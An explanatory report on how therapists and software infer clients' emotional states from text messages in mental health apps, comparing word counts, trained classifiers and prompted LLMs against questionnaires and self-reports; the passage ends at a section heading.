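# Inferring emotional state and struggles from messages in mental health apps: what language cues can and cannot show

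## Client messages and the claims drawn from them

Mental health apps connect people who want help with therapists, coaches and, increasingly, chatbots, and much of that help happens in writing. A client (anyone who uses such an app for help with their own mental health) writes a message, a journal entry or a short check-in. A therapist or software then infers from the words that the client sounds guilty, is losing motivation or may be depressed. Therapists have always drawn such conclusions from what people tell them, but software can now do it for every message on a platform and send the results to the clinician, the company or the client.

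A *reading* is a conclusion about a client's emotional state or struggles drawn from their messages, and *cues* are the words or patterns behind it. Some readings concern only a sentence ("this sounds frustrated"), others concern a person, and a few come close to a medical opinion. These kinds of readings need very different evidence, but the companies that sell them do not always distinguish between them.

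### Where the text comes from and who sees it

Talkspace, a large American online therapy company, offers video sessions, but its clients mainly communicate with their therapists by text message, and each side replies in its own time. The reporter Annie Gilbertson explained this to Hepburn in *What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?* Coaches on wellness platforms use similar chats.

Some clients prefer writing for reasons that affect what they write. *Suitability of Text-Based Communications for the Delivery of Psychological Therapeutic Services* (Dwyer, de Almeida Neto and colleagues, 2021) describes children who used the chat line of a Dutch helpline and liked the anonymity, the privacy and the control over how they came across. Other children found chat impersonal and preferred the phone. Control over self-presentation is good for the child, but it makes the text harder to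 interpret because the writer has had time to decide what to leave out.

Homework is a second source of client text. Therapists ask clients to fill in worksheets, keep journals and log their moods between sessions, and then have to make sense of this material before the next appointment. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 licensed therapists who assign such work. They described the strain of piecing together check-ins, thought records and free reflections by hand.

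Grow Therapy, an American network of therapists, runs a chatbot called "coach" for clients to use between sessions. Nearly 80,000 clients used it in its first five months, according to the company's white paper, *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026). The client's therapist can read the conversations, and an internal clinical team reviews some of them. Wysa, a chatbot company, lets patients decide whether to share their chats with a therapist. Clients also bring in interpretations from general chatbots that no clinic has set up. WBUR (2026) reported on Suzi Sanford, a marketing manager in Massachusetts, who asked the chatbot Claude for a summary of her recent chats the day before a therapy appointment. The summary listed job and relationship stresses and recurring feelings of being "unseen" and "unheard".

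People may write the same sentence for a therapist who will reply, for a machine, or for nobody. Research covers these settings unevenly. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* (Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 102 studies that applied language software to care delivered by humans. Only 23 drew on online messages. About three quarters used live therapy sessions or clinical interviews and tasks, in which people produce far more words than in a two-line text.

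### What software adds

For the person on the receiving end, software output comes in roughly four forms: labels, summaries, trends and alerts.

After each entry, the journaling app Mindsera names the emotions it detects from "specific words and sentences" (Mindsera, *Entry analysis* help page), and users can then follow an emotion over weeks. Summaries are now common on therapy platforms. Talkspace has a tool that reviews a client's past sessions and lists symptoms, clinical concerns, goals and possible strategies for the therapist to consider. Talkspace's *How AI Can Support Very Human Mental Health Care* (2026) presents the tool only as an aid to preparation. In a Grow Therapy feature launched in August 2025, clients write about their week, software proposes a short list of themes such as "work stress", and the client edits, sends or deletes the list (Grow Therapy, 2025).

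Alerts reach therapists without anyone having to look for them. Talkspace's *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* says the company's software scans client messages for signs of self-harm risk and sends the therapist an urgent notice when it finds them. Every alert depends on a score crossing a threshold that a person chose.

The summary deserves the most suspicion of the four because it replaces the client's own words. Wang and colleagues built a partial remedy into TheraTrack, a prototype that summarises homework with a large language model (LLM), a general text model that people can instruct in plain words. Each summary links to the original entries, and the 14 therapists who tried the tool used those links to check the summaries. Therapists can use the links to catch a summary that misstates an entry, but not to tell whether the entry gave a fair picture of the client's week.

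### One message, taken apart

Suppose a client sends a therapist the following (invented) message on a Thursday evening:

> Missed the deadline again. My fault, should've started earlier. Can't face the worksheet this week lol.

| The client's words | What the client states | What a reader may add |
|---|---|---|
| "Missed the deadline again" | A deadline passed, and it was not the first | The deadline was at work; there is a pattern; the client is frustrated |
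| "My fault, should've started earlier" | The client takes the blame and names a mistake | Guilt or shame; harsh self-criticism; perfectionism |
| "Can't face the worksheet this week" | The client does not expect to do the worksheet | Avoidance; exhaustion; low motivation; depression |
| "lol" | Nothing definite | Irony; embarrassment; an attempt to keep the therapist from worrying |

The message contains no emotion word. Everything in the right-hand column comes from the reader's knowledge of how people talk, and some of it is probably right. But "my fault" may also be a calm, accurate account of a late start, and people also write "can't face" when they are merely busy.

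Software might label this message "guilt". A summary might be "client reports self-blame and avoidance of homework", which sounds like a record of what the client said but is partly interpretation. By next week, the therapist may remember the summary but not the "lol" in the original message.

### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who reads the message could conclude any of these:

1. The text expresses an emotion, here guilt.
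2. The client felt guilty when writing it.
3. The client has a lasting trait, such as being self-critical.
4. The client has a disorder, such as depression.

Readers can settle a claim about which emotion a message expresses without consulting the client. Researchers show the message to several people, ask each which emotion it conveys, and count how often they agree. Mindsera's labels for single entries are claims of this kind, and they can be sound.

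A message can convey an emotion that the client did not feel while writing it. A hundred readers may agree that a message conveys guilt, though the client felt dreadful on Wednesday and typed it on Thursday without feeling much. The main evidence for a felt emotion is the client's own report, preferably made close to the time of writing. Ramotar and colleagues infer feelings from language when they write that "language patterns suggest clients feel better" by the end of most conversations with Grow Therapy's chatbot. They call this an early signal and "not clinical proof", but the white paper includes no client ratings to compare with the language patterns. People also tend to end conversations politely, so a closing "thanks, that helps" would look like improvement whether or not anything had improved.

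Inferring a trait requires repeated observation, over weeks and in more than one kind of situation. It also requires some comparison with other people, not just tracking how one client changes over time. One missed deadline provides neither. Mindsera's *Deep Analysis* help page makes three successively larger claims. It offers to show the emotions "present in your journal", then an overview of "your emotional states", and then a personality analysis on the Big Five, the standard model of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). It also says that users' personality type "adapts and evolves" with their entries. A personality score that changes with recent journal entries may be tracking recent moods or topics.

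The claim that a client has a disorder requires the most evidence. A diagnosis of major depression requires several symptoms together for at least two weeks, along with distress or trouble functioning, and a clinician must rule out other explanations. Companies are somewhat careful about making such claims. BetterHelp, one of the largest online therapy companies, states in *Where clinical excellence meets responsible AI* that its AI does not diagnose. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told TD Securities that algorithms run behind all of the company's conversations and detect suicide risk, violence risk and substance use, as well as conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and psychosis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says Talkspace's new chatbot, Tee, can identify "evidence of" delusion, mania or OCD, and that a live clinician takes over the conversations it flags. "Evidence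 of OCD" is a weaker claim than "has OCD", and the clinician's review is meant to determine whether the stronger claim is true. A therapist who sees only the name of a disorder on a screen may not notice whether it refers to evidence of the disorder or a diagnosis.

The claims grow stronger down the list, but none follows from the others. A severely depressed client can write cheerful messages, and a client can feel guilt without putting it into words. Evidence for one claim therefore does not establish the claims above or below it.

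To train and score a model that sorts texts into categories, researchers need *ground truth*, a set of correct answers. Malgaroli and colleagues found that clinicians supplied the ground truth in 31 of the 102 studies they reviewed, through diagnoses, assessments or judgements of suicide risk. Clients supplied it in 29, mostly through symptom questionnaires, and raters annotated the text in 26. Close agreement with raters is evidence that a model can predict how a text strikes readers, but little evidence that it can predict a diagnosis.

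### Measuring agreement

Most of the evidence on these claims comes as a handful of statistics. All of them are simple with small numbers.

*Correlation*, written r, describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. In an invented example, software scores the distress in five clients' messages as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the same clients score 12, 4, 16, 8 and 20 on a depression questionnaire. The correlation is 0.5, which psychologists would usually call large. Squaring it gives the *share of variance explained*, 0.25, which means the text scores account for a quarter of the spread in the questionnaire scores. The best straight-line predictions from the text would be 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. If 10 or more counts as elevated, those predictions misclassify three of the five clients. Other numbers could produce fewer errors, but a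 correlation that is large for a group can still be a poor guide to one person.

Dwyer and colleagues summarise a small survey of Talkspace clients in which the quality of the relationship with the therapist accounted for 30% of the variance in reported improvement. For a single predictor, that is a correlation of about 0.55, which does not show that the relationship caused the improvement.

Labels need other measures. For example, human raters might judge that 10 of 100 messages express self-blame, while software marks 12, including 6 of the raters' 10.

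- *Precision* is the share of the software's marks that are right: 6 of 12, or 0.50.
- *Recall* is the share of the true cases that the software finds: 6 of 10, or 0.60.
- *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55. It is high only when both are high.

Plain accuracy makes software look better than it is when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. The software made 6 false marks and 4 misses, so it was right on 90 of the 100 messages, but a program that never marked anything would also be right on 90.

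*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of luck by comparing the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance if each kept their own rate of marking. Here the software is one rater and the humans are the other, and they agree on 90% of messages. By chance, both would mark a message 1.2% of the time (0.12 × 0.10) and both would leave it unmarked 79.2% of the time (0.88 × 0.90), for a total chance agreement of 80.4%. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.900 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 between two of its researchers, who coded published papers for such things as whether an evaluation had involved human judges. Raters who must name the emotion in a message of three short sentences have less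 to go on than those researchers, who were coding mostly matters of fact and had a whole paper to check.

These numbers don't establish what a score means. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of the score. Software that labelled every message containing "lol" as "amused" would be perfectly reliable but, for the Thursday message, almost certainly wrong. Because validity applies to an interpretation, the same score can be valid as a measure of expressed guilt but not of depression.

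Arnaout and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity. A score should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), should not simply track something else (discriminant validity), and should relate to outcomes outside the test, such as hospital admission (criterion validity). They also examined 135 papers on language software and mental health and found that half relied only on standard technical metrics such as accuracy and F1. Those metrics can establish that software reproduces a set of labels, but not whether the labels were worth reproducing.

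### The questionnaires behind the numbers

Researchers who want a firmer measure than raters' opinions usually use short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) lists nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and feelings of failure. People rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 omits the item on self-harm and thoughts of death. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven items and a maximum score of 21.

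These questionnaires record the client's own report, which gives them an authority that no outside reading of a message has. They are also cheap and widely used. But they cover two weeks, so they cannot confirm what a client felt while typing a particular message. A high total is a reason to assess the client for depression, but it is not a diagnosis.

A more basic problem is that many people do not answer the Patient Health Questionnaire as written. The instructions concern being *bothered* by symptoms, while the answer options are given in days. In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) asked 503 American adults and a clinical sample of 349 people with moderate to severe depression how they had chosen their answers. Only 21.3% of the general sample and 11.7% of the clinical sample had answered mainly by how often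 the problems bothered them, as the instructions require. The others had answered by how often the symptoms occurred, or had mixed the two.

The researchers also asked participants how they would answer the item on sleeping too much if they overslept nearly every day and were quite comfortable with it. The correct answer is 0, yet 40% of the general sample and 75.1% of the clinical sample chose 3, the maximum. A mother in the interview study *Evaluation of perinatal anxiety assessment measures* described a real case of this when discussing a similar question. She had sometimes felt down, but "I haven't been bothered by it, I've kind of accepted that". Two people who have had the same experiences over a fortnight can therefore get different scores.

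It is less clear how much this affects total scores. Panayiotou and colleagues found no difference in average PHQ-8 totals between people who read the instructions differently, although the groups differed in how individual items related to a second depression questionnaire. The study used a slightly adapted PHQ-8 and only American samples. A trial that Epocrates reported in 2026 suggests a larger effect. Participants completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 twice in one phone call, and for half of them the interviewer stressed the word "bothered" before the second round. Within minutes, that group's depression scores fell by an average of 2.6 points and their anxiety scores by 3.2, while the control group's scores hardly changed.

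BetterHelp reports that 78% of clients who started with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more improved within 12 weeks, but it counts any drop in score as improvement. A fall from 12 to 11 counts, even though it is less than half the change that one stressed word produced. People who join at a low point also tend to get better without help, so some of the 78% would have improved anyway.

These problems limit what comparison with a questionnaire can show about software that estimates depression from text. Random error in a questionnaire lowers any correlation with it. If its reliability is 0.8, even a perfect measure of depression would correlate with it at only about 0.89, the square root of 0.8. Misread instructions are worse than random error because people appear to misread them the same way each time. Most people in Panayiotou and colleagues' samples said they still would not go by "bothered" alone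 in future, even after being told the difference. A model trained to predict PHQ totals from messages therefore learns to predict how people interpret the instructions as well as their symptoms.

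## How software turns a message into a reading

Software can produce a reading of the Thursday message in three main ways. It can count words from fixed lists, run the text through a model trained on labelled examples, or give an LLM written instructions. Researchers adopted these methods in roughly that order, but all three remain in use.

### Counting words

The best-known word-count program is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count). It has word lists for categories such as sadness ("sad", "cry"), health ("alcohol", "rash") and first-person pronouns ("I", "me", "my"). The program checks each word of a text against these lists and reports the percentage of words that fall in each category.

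The Thursday message has 16 words. "My" is its only first-person pronoun, so first-person pronouns make up 6.25% of the text. The message contains no words from a list of words like "sad" and "cry". Many tools also calculate *sentiment*, meaning how positive or negative a text is, by subtracting the percentage of negative words from the percentage of positive ones. Suppose the negative list contains "missed" and "fault", and the positive list contains "lol". The score is 6.25 − 12.5 = −6.25. Without "lol", the score would be −13.3, more than twice as negative.

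Anyone can check this arithmetic, and the same text always gets the same score. Burkhardt, Pullmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing emotion feature extraction approaches for predicting depression and anxiety* that word counting also needs little enough computing power to run on a client's phone, which keeps the messages private.

The weakness of this method is that it scores each word separately. "Not bad" scores as bad unless someone has added a rule for negation. If a client writes "my sister calls me useless, which is rubbish", both "useless" and "rubbish" add to the client's negative score. The method also misses words that the writer leaves out. The writer of the Thursday message dropped "I" from all three sentences, as people often do in texts, so the software counts one self-reference where a human reader would find four.

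*Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with messages from Talkspace clients. The study examined psychological distance, the degree to which people view a situation from the outside. Its word-count measure averages the proportion of verbs that are not in the present tense and the proportion of pronouns other than "I", "me" and "my". A cheerful message about a weekend of yoga and card games got the highest possible score only because the client had written "we" and used the past tense. Some short messages got no score, since about 7% of messages had no verb to count and 9% had no pronoun.

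### Training a classifier

A *classifier* is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign texts to categories. Many emotion classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its layers then adjust each token's numbers according to the tokens around it, so "bad" gets different numbers when it follows "not". A final step converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each emotion.

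For the Thursday message, the scores might be 0.48 for disappointment, 0.36 for remorse and 0.15 for amusement (invented numbers). Someone must then choose a threshold for applying a label. At 0.3 the message gets two labels, at 0.4 it gets only "disappointment", and at 0.5 it gets none.

A classifier trained on GoEmotions, a popular set of labelled texts, cannot label a message "guilt" because the set has no such category. The closest is "remorse". Shame, hopelessness and exhaustion are also missing. *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts* (Lalk, Targan and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 54,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit, each 3 to 30 words long, which three raters labelled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral".

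During training, the model scores a comment, and an algorithm compares the scores with the raters' labels and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. This happens many thousands of times. The process doesn't use what the commenter felt, so even a perfect result in training would only mean that the model matched how strangers read short public posts. If raters usually took "lol" as amusement, the model learns to label it as amusement, even if half the people who typed it were embarrassed.

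Those strangers often disagreed. Lalk and colleagues report kappas (agreement beyond chance) from 0.33 for grief to 0.47 for admiration. Messages from people in treatment are no easier to judge. In *Validating Automated Sentiment Analysis of Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Patient Texts* (Provoost, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2019), 52 psychology students judged 493 texts from online therapy. They agreed moderately on overall sentiment and poorly on specific emotions. A Dutch sentiment program agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other.

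Training text and client text also come from different people. Burkhardt and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young men, while 79% of the Talkspace clients in their study were women. Lalk and colleagues machine-translated GoEmotions into German, trained a classifier on it and applied it to 553 therapy sessions. On held-out Reddit comments, the classifier reached an average F1 of 0.45 across the emotions, about the same as the original English classifier. Nobody had labelled the therapy sessions for emotion, so the classifier's accuracy on them is unknown.

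A classifier that usually handles context well can still get an obvious case wrong. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, scored 751 therapy sessions with a BERT model that other researchers had tested on sentences from film reviews. The model correctly labelled those sentences as positive or negative 93% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 55.5% when it had to choose among five grades of sentiment. In one therapy session, a client describing progress said there was "less overwhelm", and the model marked the remark as negative.

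Researchers usually deal with such errors by averaging over many sentences. The clients in Lalk and colleagues' study spoke roughly 420 sentences per session, and predictions built from the session averages correlated at 0.50 with the clients' own symptom ratings. Random errors largely cancel out over that many sentences, but not over the three in the Thursday message. Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction, however many sentences there are.

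### Instructing an LLM

An LLM needs no labelled examples for a new task. Someone describes the task in words, and software sends this description (the *prompt*) to the model together with the message. For the Thursday message, the prompt could be:

> Self-blame means holding oneself responsible for something bad that happened. Does the client's last message express self-blame? Use the five earlier messages only as background. Answer yes, no or unclear, and quote the words that support the answer.

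The answer would probably be "yes", with "My fault, should've started earlier" as the quotation. If self-blame were defined as *condemning* oneself, "unclear" would be the better answer, because the client may just be admitting to a late start. Earlier messages might help to settle the question. If the client had written on Monday that the boss had brought the deadline forward without warning, "my fault" would look like taking on too much blame.

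Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, used a similar prompt on 2,478 conversations about grief from Crisis Text Line, an American service in which trained volunteers support people in crisis by text. All the people seeking help were Black. The researchers gave a small LLM the five previous messages and a list of 37 emotions with definitions. They told it to give most weight to the latest message and to return one label and a one-sentence reason.

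The researchers also ran the same model without the earlier messages. The model classified 63.7% of the people seeking help as ending their conversation on a positive emotion when it had the earlier messages, but only 37.6% when it didn't. A service could report either figure as the share of people it had helped, based on the same conversations.

Gong and colleagues prefer the version with context because its labels change less erratically from one message to the next. But steadier labels are not necessarily more accurate. After five hopeless messages, a model may label the next one "hopeless" too, and a volunteer's encouraging words may push the next label towards "hopeful". When the researchers checked 493 messages against human labels, the version without context matched more often (37% against 30%). They attribute this to the human labels, which also ignored the context, so the test does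 not show which version is more accurate.

Gong and colleagues sorted the 37 emotions into positive and negative using a word list that rates "longing" as positive, along with "self", their label for both self-doubt and self-awareness. A message that expresses longing for a dead parent therefore counts as a positive ending.

Software can also label an unemotional message with emotion from earlier messages. Gong and colleagues found that openers such as "Ok" could be labeled with emotions from the surrounding conversation. They removed such openers before studying how emotions changed, but kept short replies in the middle of conversations.

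The table below compares the three methods on features that often matter in client messages. It gives general tendencies because few studies have measured these features individually.

| Feature of the message | Word counts | Trained classifier | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation ("not bad") | Miss it without added rules | Usually catches it | Usually catches it |
| Sarcasm, "lol" | Take it at face value | Catches it if the training texts had similar cases | Often catches it, but may see irony where there is none |
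| Emoji | Count those on the list | Uses those in the model's vocabulary | Uses most, but misses private meanings |
| Quoted speech | Credit it to the client | Often credits it to the client | Can usually separate it, especially if the prompt asks |
| Very short messages | One word can swing the score | Has little to go on | May fill the gap from earlier messages |
| Earlier conversation | Ignore it | Usually ignores it | Uses whatever the software supplies |
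| Facts outside the text | Ignore them | Ignores them | Uses only those in the prompt |

The last row matters most for the Thursday message, because no method can determine from its 16 words whether the deadline was important or whether the client had spent the week caring for a sick child.

### Different answers to the same question

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and software normally picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. Two runs on the same message can therefore give different answers.

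Abdou and colleagues found a way around this problem. They defined psychological distance in a prompt, asked for a rating from A (lowest) to E (highest), and used the model's probabilities for the five letters to calculate a weighted average, counting A as 1 and E as 5. Suppose an LLM rates self-blame in the Thursday message this way, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70, and it stays the same on every run. If the software instead picked a letter at random according to these probabilities, the answer would be D in 40% of runs, E in 25% and C in 20%. However, the average doesn't show how the probabilities are spread. A score near 3 can come from a high probability for C or from probabilities split between A and E.

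A repeatable score can still change with the model. Abdou and colleagues got consistent results from a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When they gave the same prompt to a version with 8 billion, the links between scores and clients' symptoms became weak and inconsistent. In Gong and colleagues' tests, however, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat an older one with 8 billion. If an app changes its model during a client's treatment, their scores may jump even if their writing hasn't changed. The company can check for this by running old messages through both models.

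The wording of the prompt also affects the reading. Some of this variation is legitimate, since changing the definition of self-blame changes what is being measured. Variation is more worrying when two prompts with the same meaning give different answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to prompts among the main unsolved problems and describes stability across repeated measurements as relatively unexplored.

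### A good reason for a wrong label

LLMs can explain their labels in words, which word counts and ordinary classifiers cannot. Therapists may find a reading more convincing when it comes with a sensible reason, but the reason can be as wrong as the label. One person wrote to Crisis Text Line about feeling alone and hiding pain from the children, and said that only a son understood. Gong and colleagues' model labelled the message "hopeful" and cited the son's understanding. The message was about loneliness, although it did mention the son, and his understanding could plausibly give someone hope.

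The writer had used features of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Gong and colleagues warn that the model's labels for such messages are probably unreliable. A therapist could not tell this from the model's reasons, because they are in the same fluent standard English whether the label is right or wrong.

Gong and colleagues asked the model for the label first and the reason second, so the reason only had to fit a label already given. Asking for the reason first lets it influence the label, but does not guarantee that the stated reason produced the label. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (Na, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also cites research that found persistent inconsistencies in the explanations of GPT-family models.

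Asking the model for quotations helps a little because, like the links in TheraTrack's summaries, they let a therapist catch invented evidence, but they don't show what the client meant. Editing the message and running it again is more informative. If the model's explanation is that "my fault" decided the label, changing the phrase to "not my fault" should change the label, and if it doesn't, the explanation was wrong.

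### Comparisons on therapy and counselling messages

A 2022 study by Burkhardt and colleagues was an early large comparison of word counts and a BERT classifier on therapy messages. It used messages from more than 6,500 Talkspace clients, who also filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire every three weeks. For each questionnaire, the researchers combined the client's messages from the preceding two weeks. They then tested how well each method's emotion scores identified clients with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

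They reported the result as an *AUROC*, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen set of messages from a client above the cut-off than to a randomly chosen set from a client below it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. LIWC's emotion words reached 0.621 and the GoEmotions classifier 0.662. Adding LIWC's counts of pronouns and of words about health and the body raised the classifier's score only to 0.671. In a model that used every feature, the most important one for depression was a count of words like "we". Neither method came close to identifying depressed clients reliably.

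Researchers have tested LLMs on ideas that are hard to capture in a word list. Abdou and colleagues compared their LLM ratings of psychological distance with a word-count measure, using messages from 3,727 Talkspace clients. The two measures correlated at only 0.51. Clients whose messages showed more distance tended to have fewer symptoms, and this link was significantly stronger for the LLM ratings than for word counts. But the LLM ratings accounted for only about 3% of the variation in symptoms. For changes within the same client, the LLM's advantage was not statistically significant.

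Some disagreements between the two methods clearly favour the LLM, such as the weekend of yoga and cards, which it rated as low in distance. It is harder to judge the case of a client who described feeling "oddly detached", like someone watching their own life from outside. Word counts gave the lowest possible distance score and the LLM gave a high one, which Abdou and colleagues count in the LLM's favour. The LLM did apply the definition correctly, but the researchers were interested in distance as a healthy way to manage emotions, and feeling detached from one's own life can be a symptom. Longer messages also tended to get slightly higher LLM ratings (a correlation of 0.16). Mateeg (2026), in *When Psychological Change Becomes Textually Latent*, a study of one person's writing, warns that software can mistake growing wordiness for progress in therapy.

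Gong and colleagues compared classifiers and LLMs on the 493 Crisis Text Line messages with human labels. They scored the models on all 37 emotions, again after merging these into seven basic categories, and again after merging them into positive, negative and neutral. The table shows how often each model matched the human label when given only the message.

| Model | 37 emotions | 7 categories | 3 categories |
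|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5% | 27.0% | 58.2% |
| BERT emotion classifier | – | 33.5% | 58.2% |
| MentalBERT (BERT with extra training on mental health text) | 14.6% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 36.9% | 66.7% | 84.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 41.8% | 68.2% | 84.4% |

The LLMs were by far the most accurate, but even the best one got the exact emotion wrong more than half the time. It was much better at telling positive from negative, so an app's report of "worthlessness" is much less reliable than a report of "negative". The BERT emotion classifier was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on a different list of 13 emotions, which the researchers had to match to their own categories, while the LLMs were given definitions of all 37.

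Outside therapy, the ranking can reverse. In *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025), classifiers trained for the task identified six emotions with at least 80% accuracy, while prompted LLMs reached only about 50%. Classifiers probably do best on text like their training examples. In *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (Vartiainen, Hull and Nook, 2026), a BERT-type model ranked first among 13 sentiment measures tested on film-review sentences, possibly because its training data included some of those sentences. An app company with thousands of carefully labelled client messages might therefore do better with its own classifier than with a general LLM.

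The LLMs in the Talkspace and Crisis Text Line studies were also far from the strongest available. Because of data agreements and privacy concerns, the researchers kept the messages on their own machines and used open models small enough to run there. Today's leading commercial models, which neither comparison included, may well do better.

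## Emotion expressed and emotion felt

The *expressed emotion* of a message is the one readers see in it, and the *felt emotion* is the one its writer was experiencing. Software trained on readers' labels estimates expressed emotion, so those labels are not enough to support an app's report to a therapist that "the client felt hopeless on Tuesday."

The emotion a writer means to convey may differ both from what they feel and from what readers see. Feelings also change between an event, the message about it and the hours afterwards, so researchers who ask people what they felt have to specify which moment they mean.

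### Four messages

The four messages below are invented. In each, the expressed emotion could easily differ from the felt one.

> Much better week, honestly! Please don't worry about me :)

A message that almost anyone would call cheerful may come from a client who has had a better week, or from one who noticed the therapist's concern last time and wants to put a stop to it. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland for social media posts they had written about events that had stirred a particular emotion. Participants labelled both what they had felt at the event and what the post expressed. They tended to leave out negative feelings, but rarely expressed feelings they had not had. Only about 2% of the posts expressing joy were about an event whose main emotion was something else. However, few people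 would choose a post that hid their feelings for a study of emotional posts, and a client who fears that the therapist will phone or alert someone has more reason to hide feelings than these participants had.

> Day 43 of being a functioning adult: cried in the car, had cereal for dinner, 10/10 would recommend

When a client jokingly recommends crying in the car, detecting the irony shows that the recommendation isn't serious. It doesn't show whether the client is in despair and can mention it only as a joke, or had a bad hour and is telling it as a funny story. In either case, unless the client is exaggerating, the therapist learns that the client cried in the car.

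> Dad's results came back, it has spread. Picked the kids up, made dinner.

A classifier might well label this neutral. Most people would infer grief, but from the event and not from the wording. The client could also be numb, or fairly calm after weeks of expecting the news. Flat wording also misled readers in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of staged customer-service chats. Participants sometimes reported annoyance where outside annotators saw a neutral message. Overall agreement between the two was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. (Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.)

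> I am SO sick of this. Nobody on that team does anything and I get blamed for all of it!!

This message would get the worst sentiment score of the four, but the client may feel much better for having sent it. If so, a chart of daily sentiment would show a dip on an evening when the client ended up feeling relieved.

Relief felt while chatting with an AI companion may not last. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 adults who chatted with role-playing AI companions for a week and then stopped for a week. People who already had problems such as depression or loneliness tended to feel better during the chats. Their moods also fluctuated more, and some groups had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. Because everyone used the companions, the study can't show that the companions caused the decline. Deng and colleagues measured emotion with self-ratings because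 they considered emotion "only weakly expressed in text".

### What writers meant and what readers saw

Identifying which emotions a writer meant to express is a fairly easy test for readers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 American social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark every emotion they believed each post expressed, choosing from the 27 GoEmotions categories plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five LLMs also labelled the posts.

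The table shows precision, recall and F1, averaged over the emotions so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Demographically similar readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The LLMs did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. When they named an emotion, they were right no more often than the readers who resembled the author. The readers' low recall may be partly due to majority voting, which discards an emotion that only one of three readers noticed. Readers who resembled the author had a small advantage over other readers, but telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

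Readers and LLMs identified emotions well when authors put them into words, such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", a post its author had marked as love, excitement and optimism. Some authors marked posts with plain emotional cues as "neutral". A few of these labels may have been careless, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an author's label from outside.

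These scores are low for a task that asked only what a post expressed. They partly reflect the long list of labels, since a reader who picks "joy" where the author picked "excitement" is wrong on both labels. The LLMs also date from 2024. But a newer and much larger test with only six emotions did not produce much higher scores. Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 posts, all with images, and had three strangers label each of 1,440 of them. The strangers' majority vote reached an F1 of 0.48 against the post authors' own labels. A small model trained on the other posts reached 0.51.

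Individual readers agreed with each other about the author's emotions more than they agreed with the author (F1 of 0.57 against 0.47). Several strangers can therefore share the same wrong impression, which is a problem for any emotion model whose makers treat agreement among raters as the correct answer.

In about 10% of the posts, the main emotion the writer felt differed from the main emotion the post expressed. On those posts, F1 for the *expressed* emotion was 0.25 lower for readers and 0.21 lower for the model. Readers may have noticed traces of the feeling the writer was covering up, or such posts may just be confusing.

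Readers identified emotions much better when they understood what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues asked readers to describe the event behind each post and compared their descriptions with the author's. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where the descriptions were least alike and 0.61 in the quarter where they were most alike. The model also improved, from 0.51 to 0.60, when the researchers trained and tested it on the authors' descriptions of the events instead of the posts. A therapist who already knows about the father's scan therefore has an advantage over software that sees one message.

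### Tests against felt emotion

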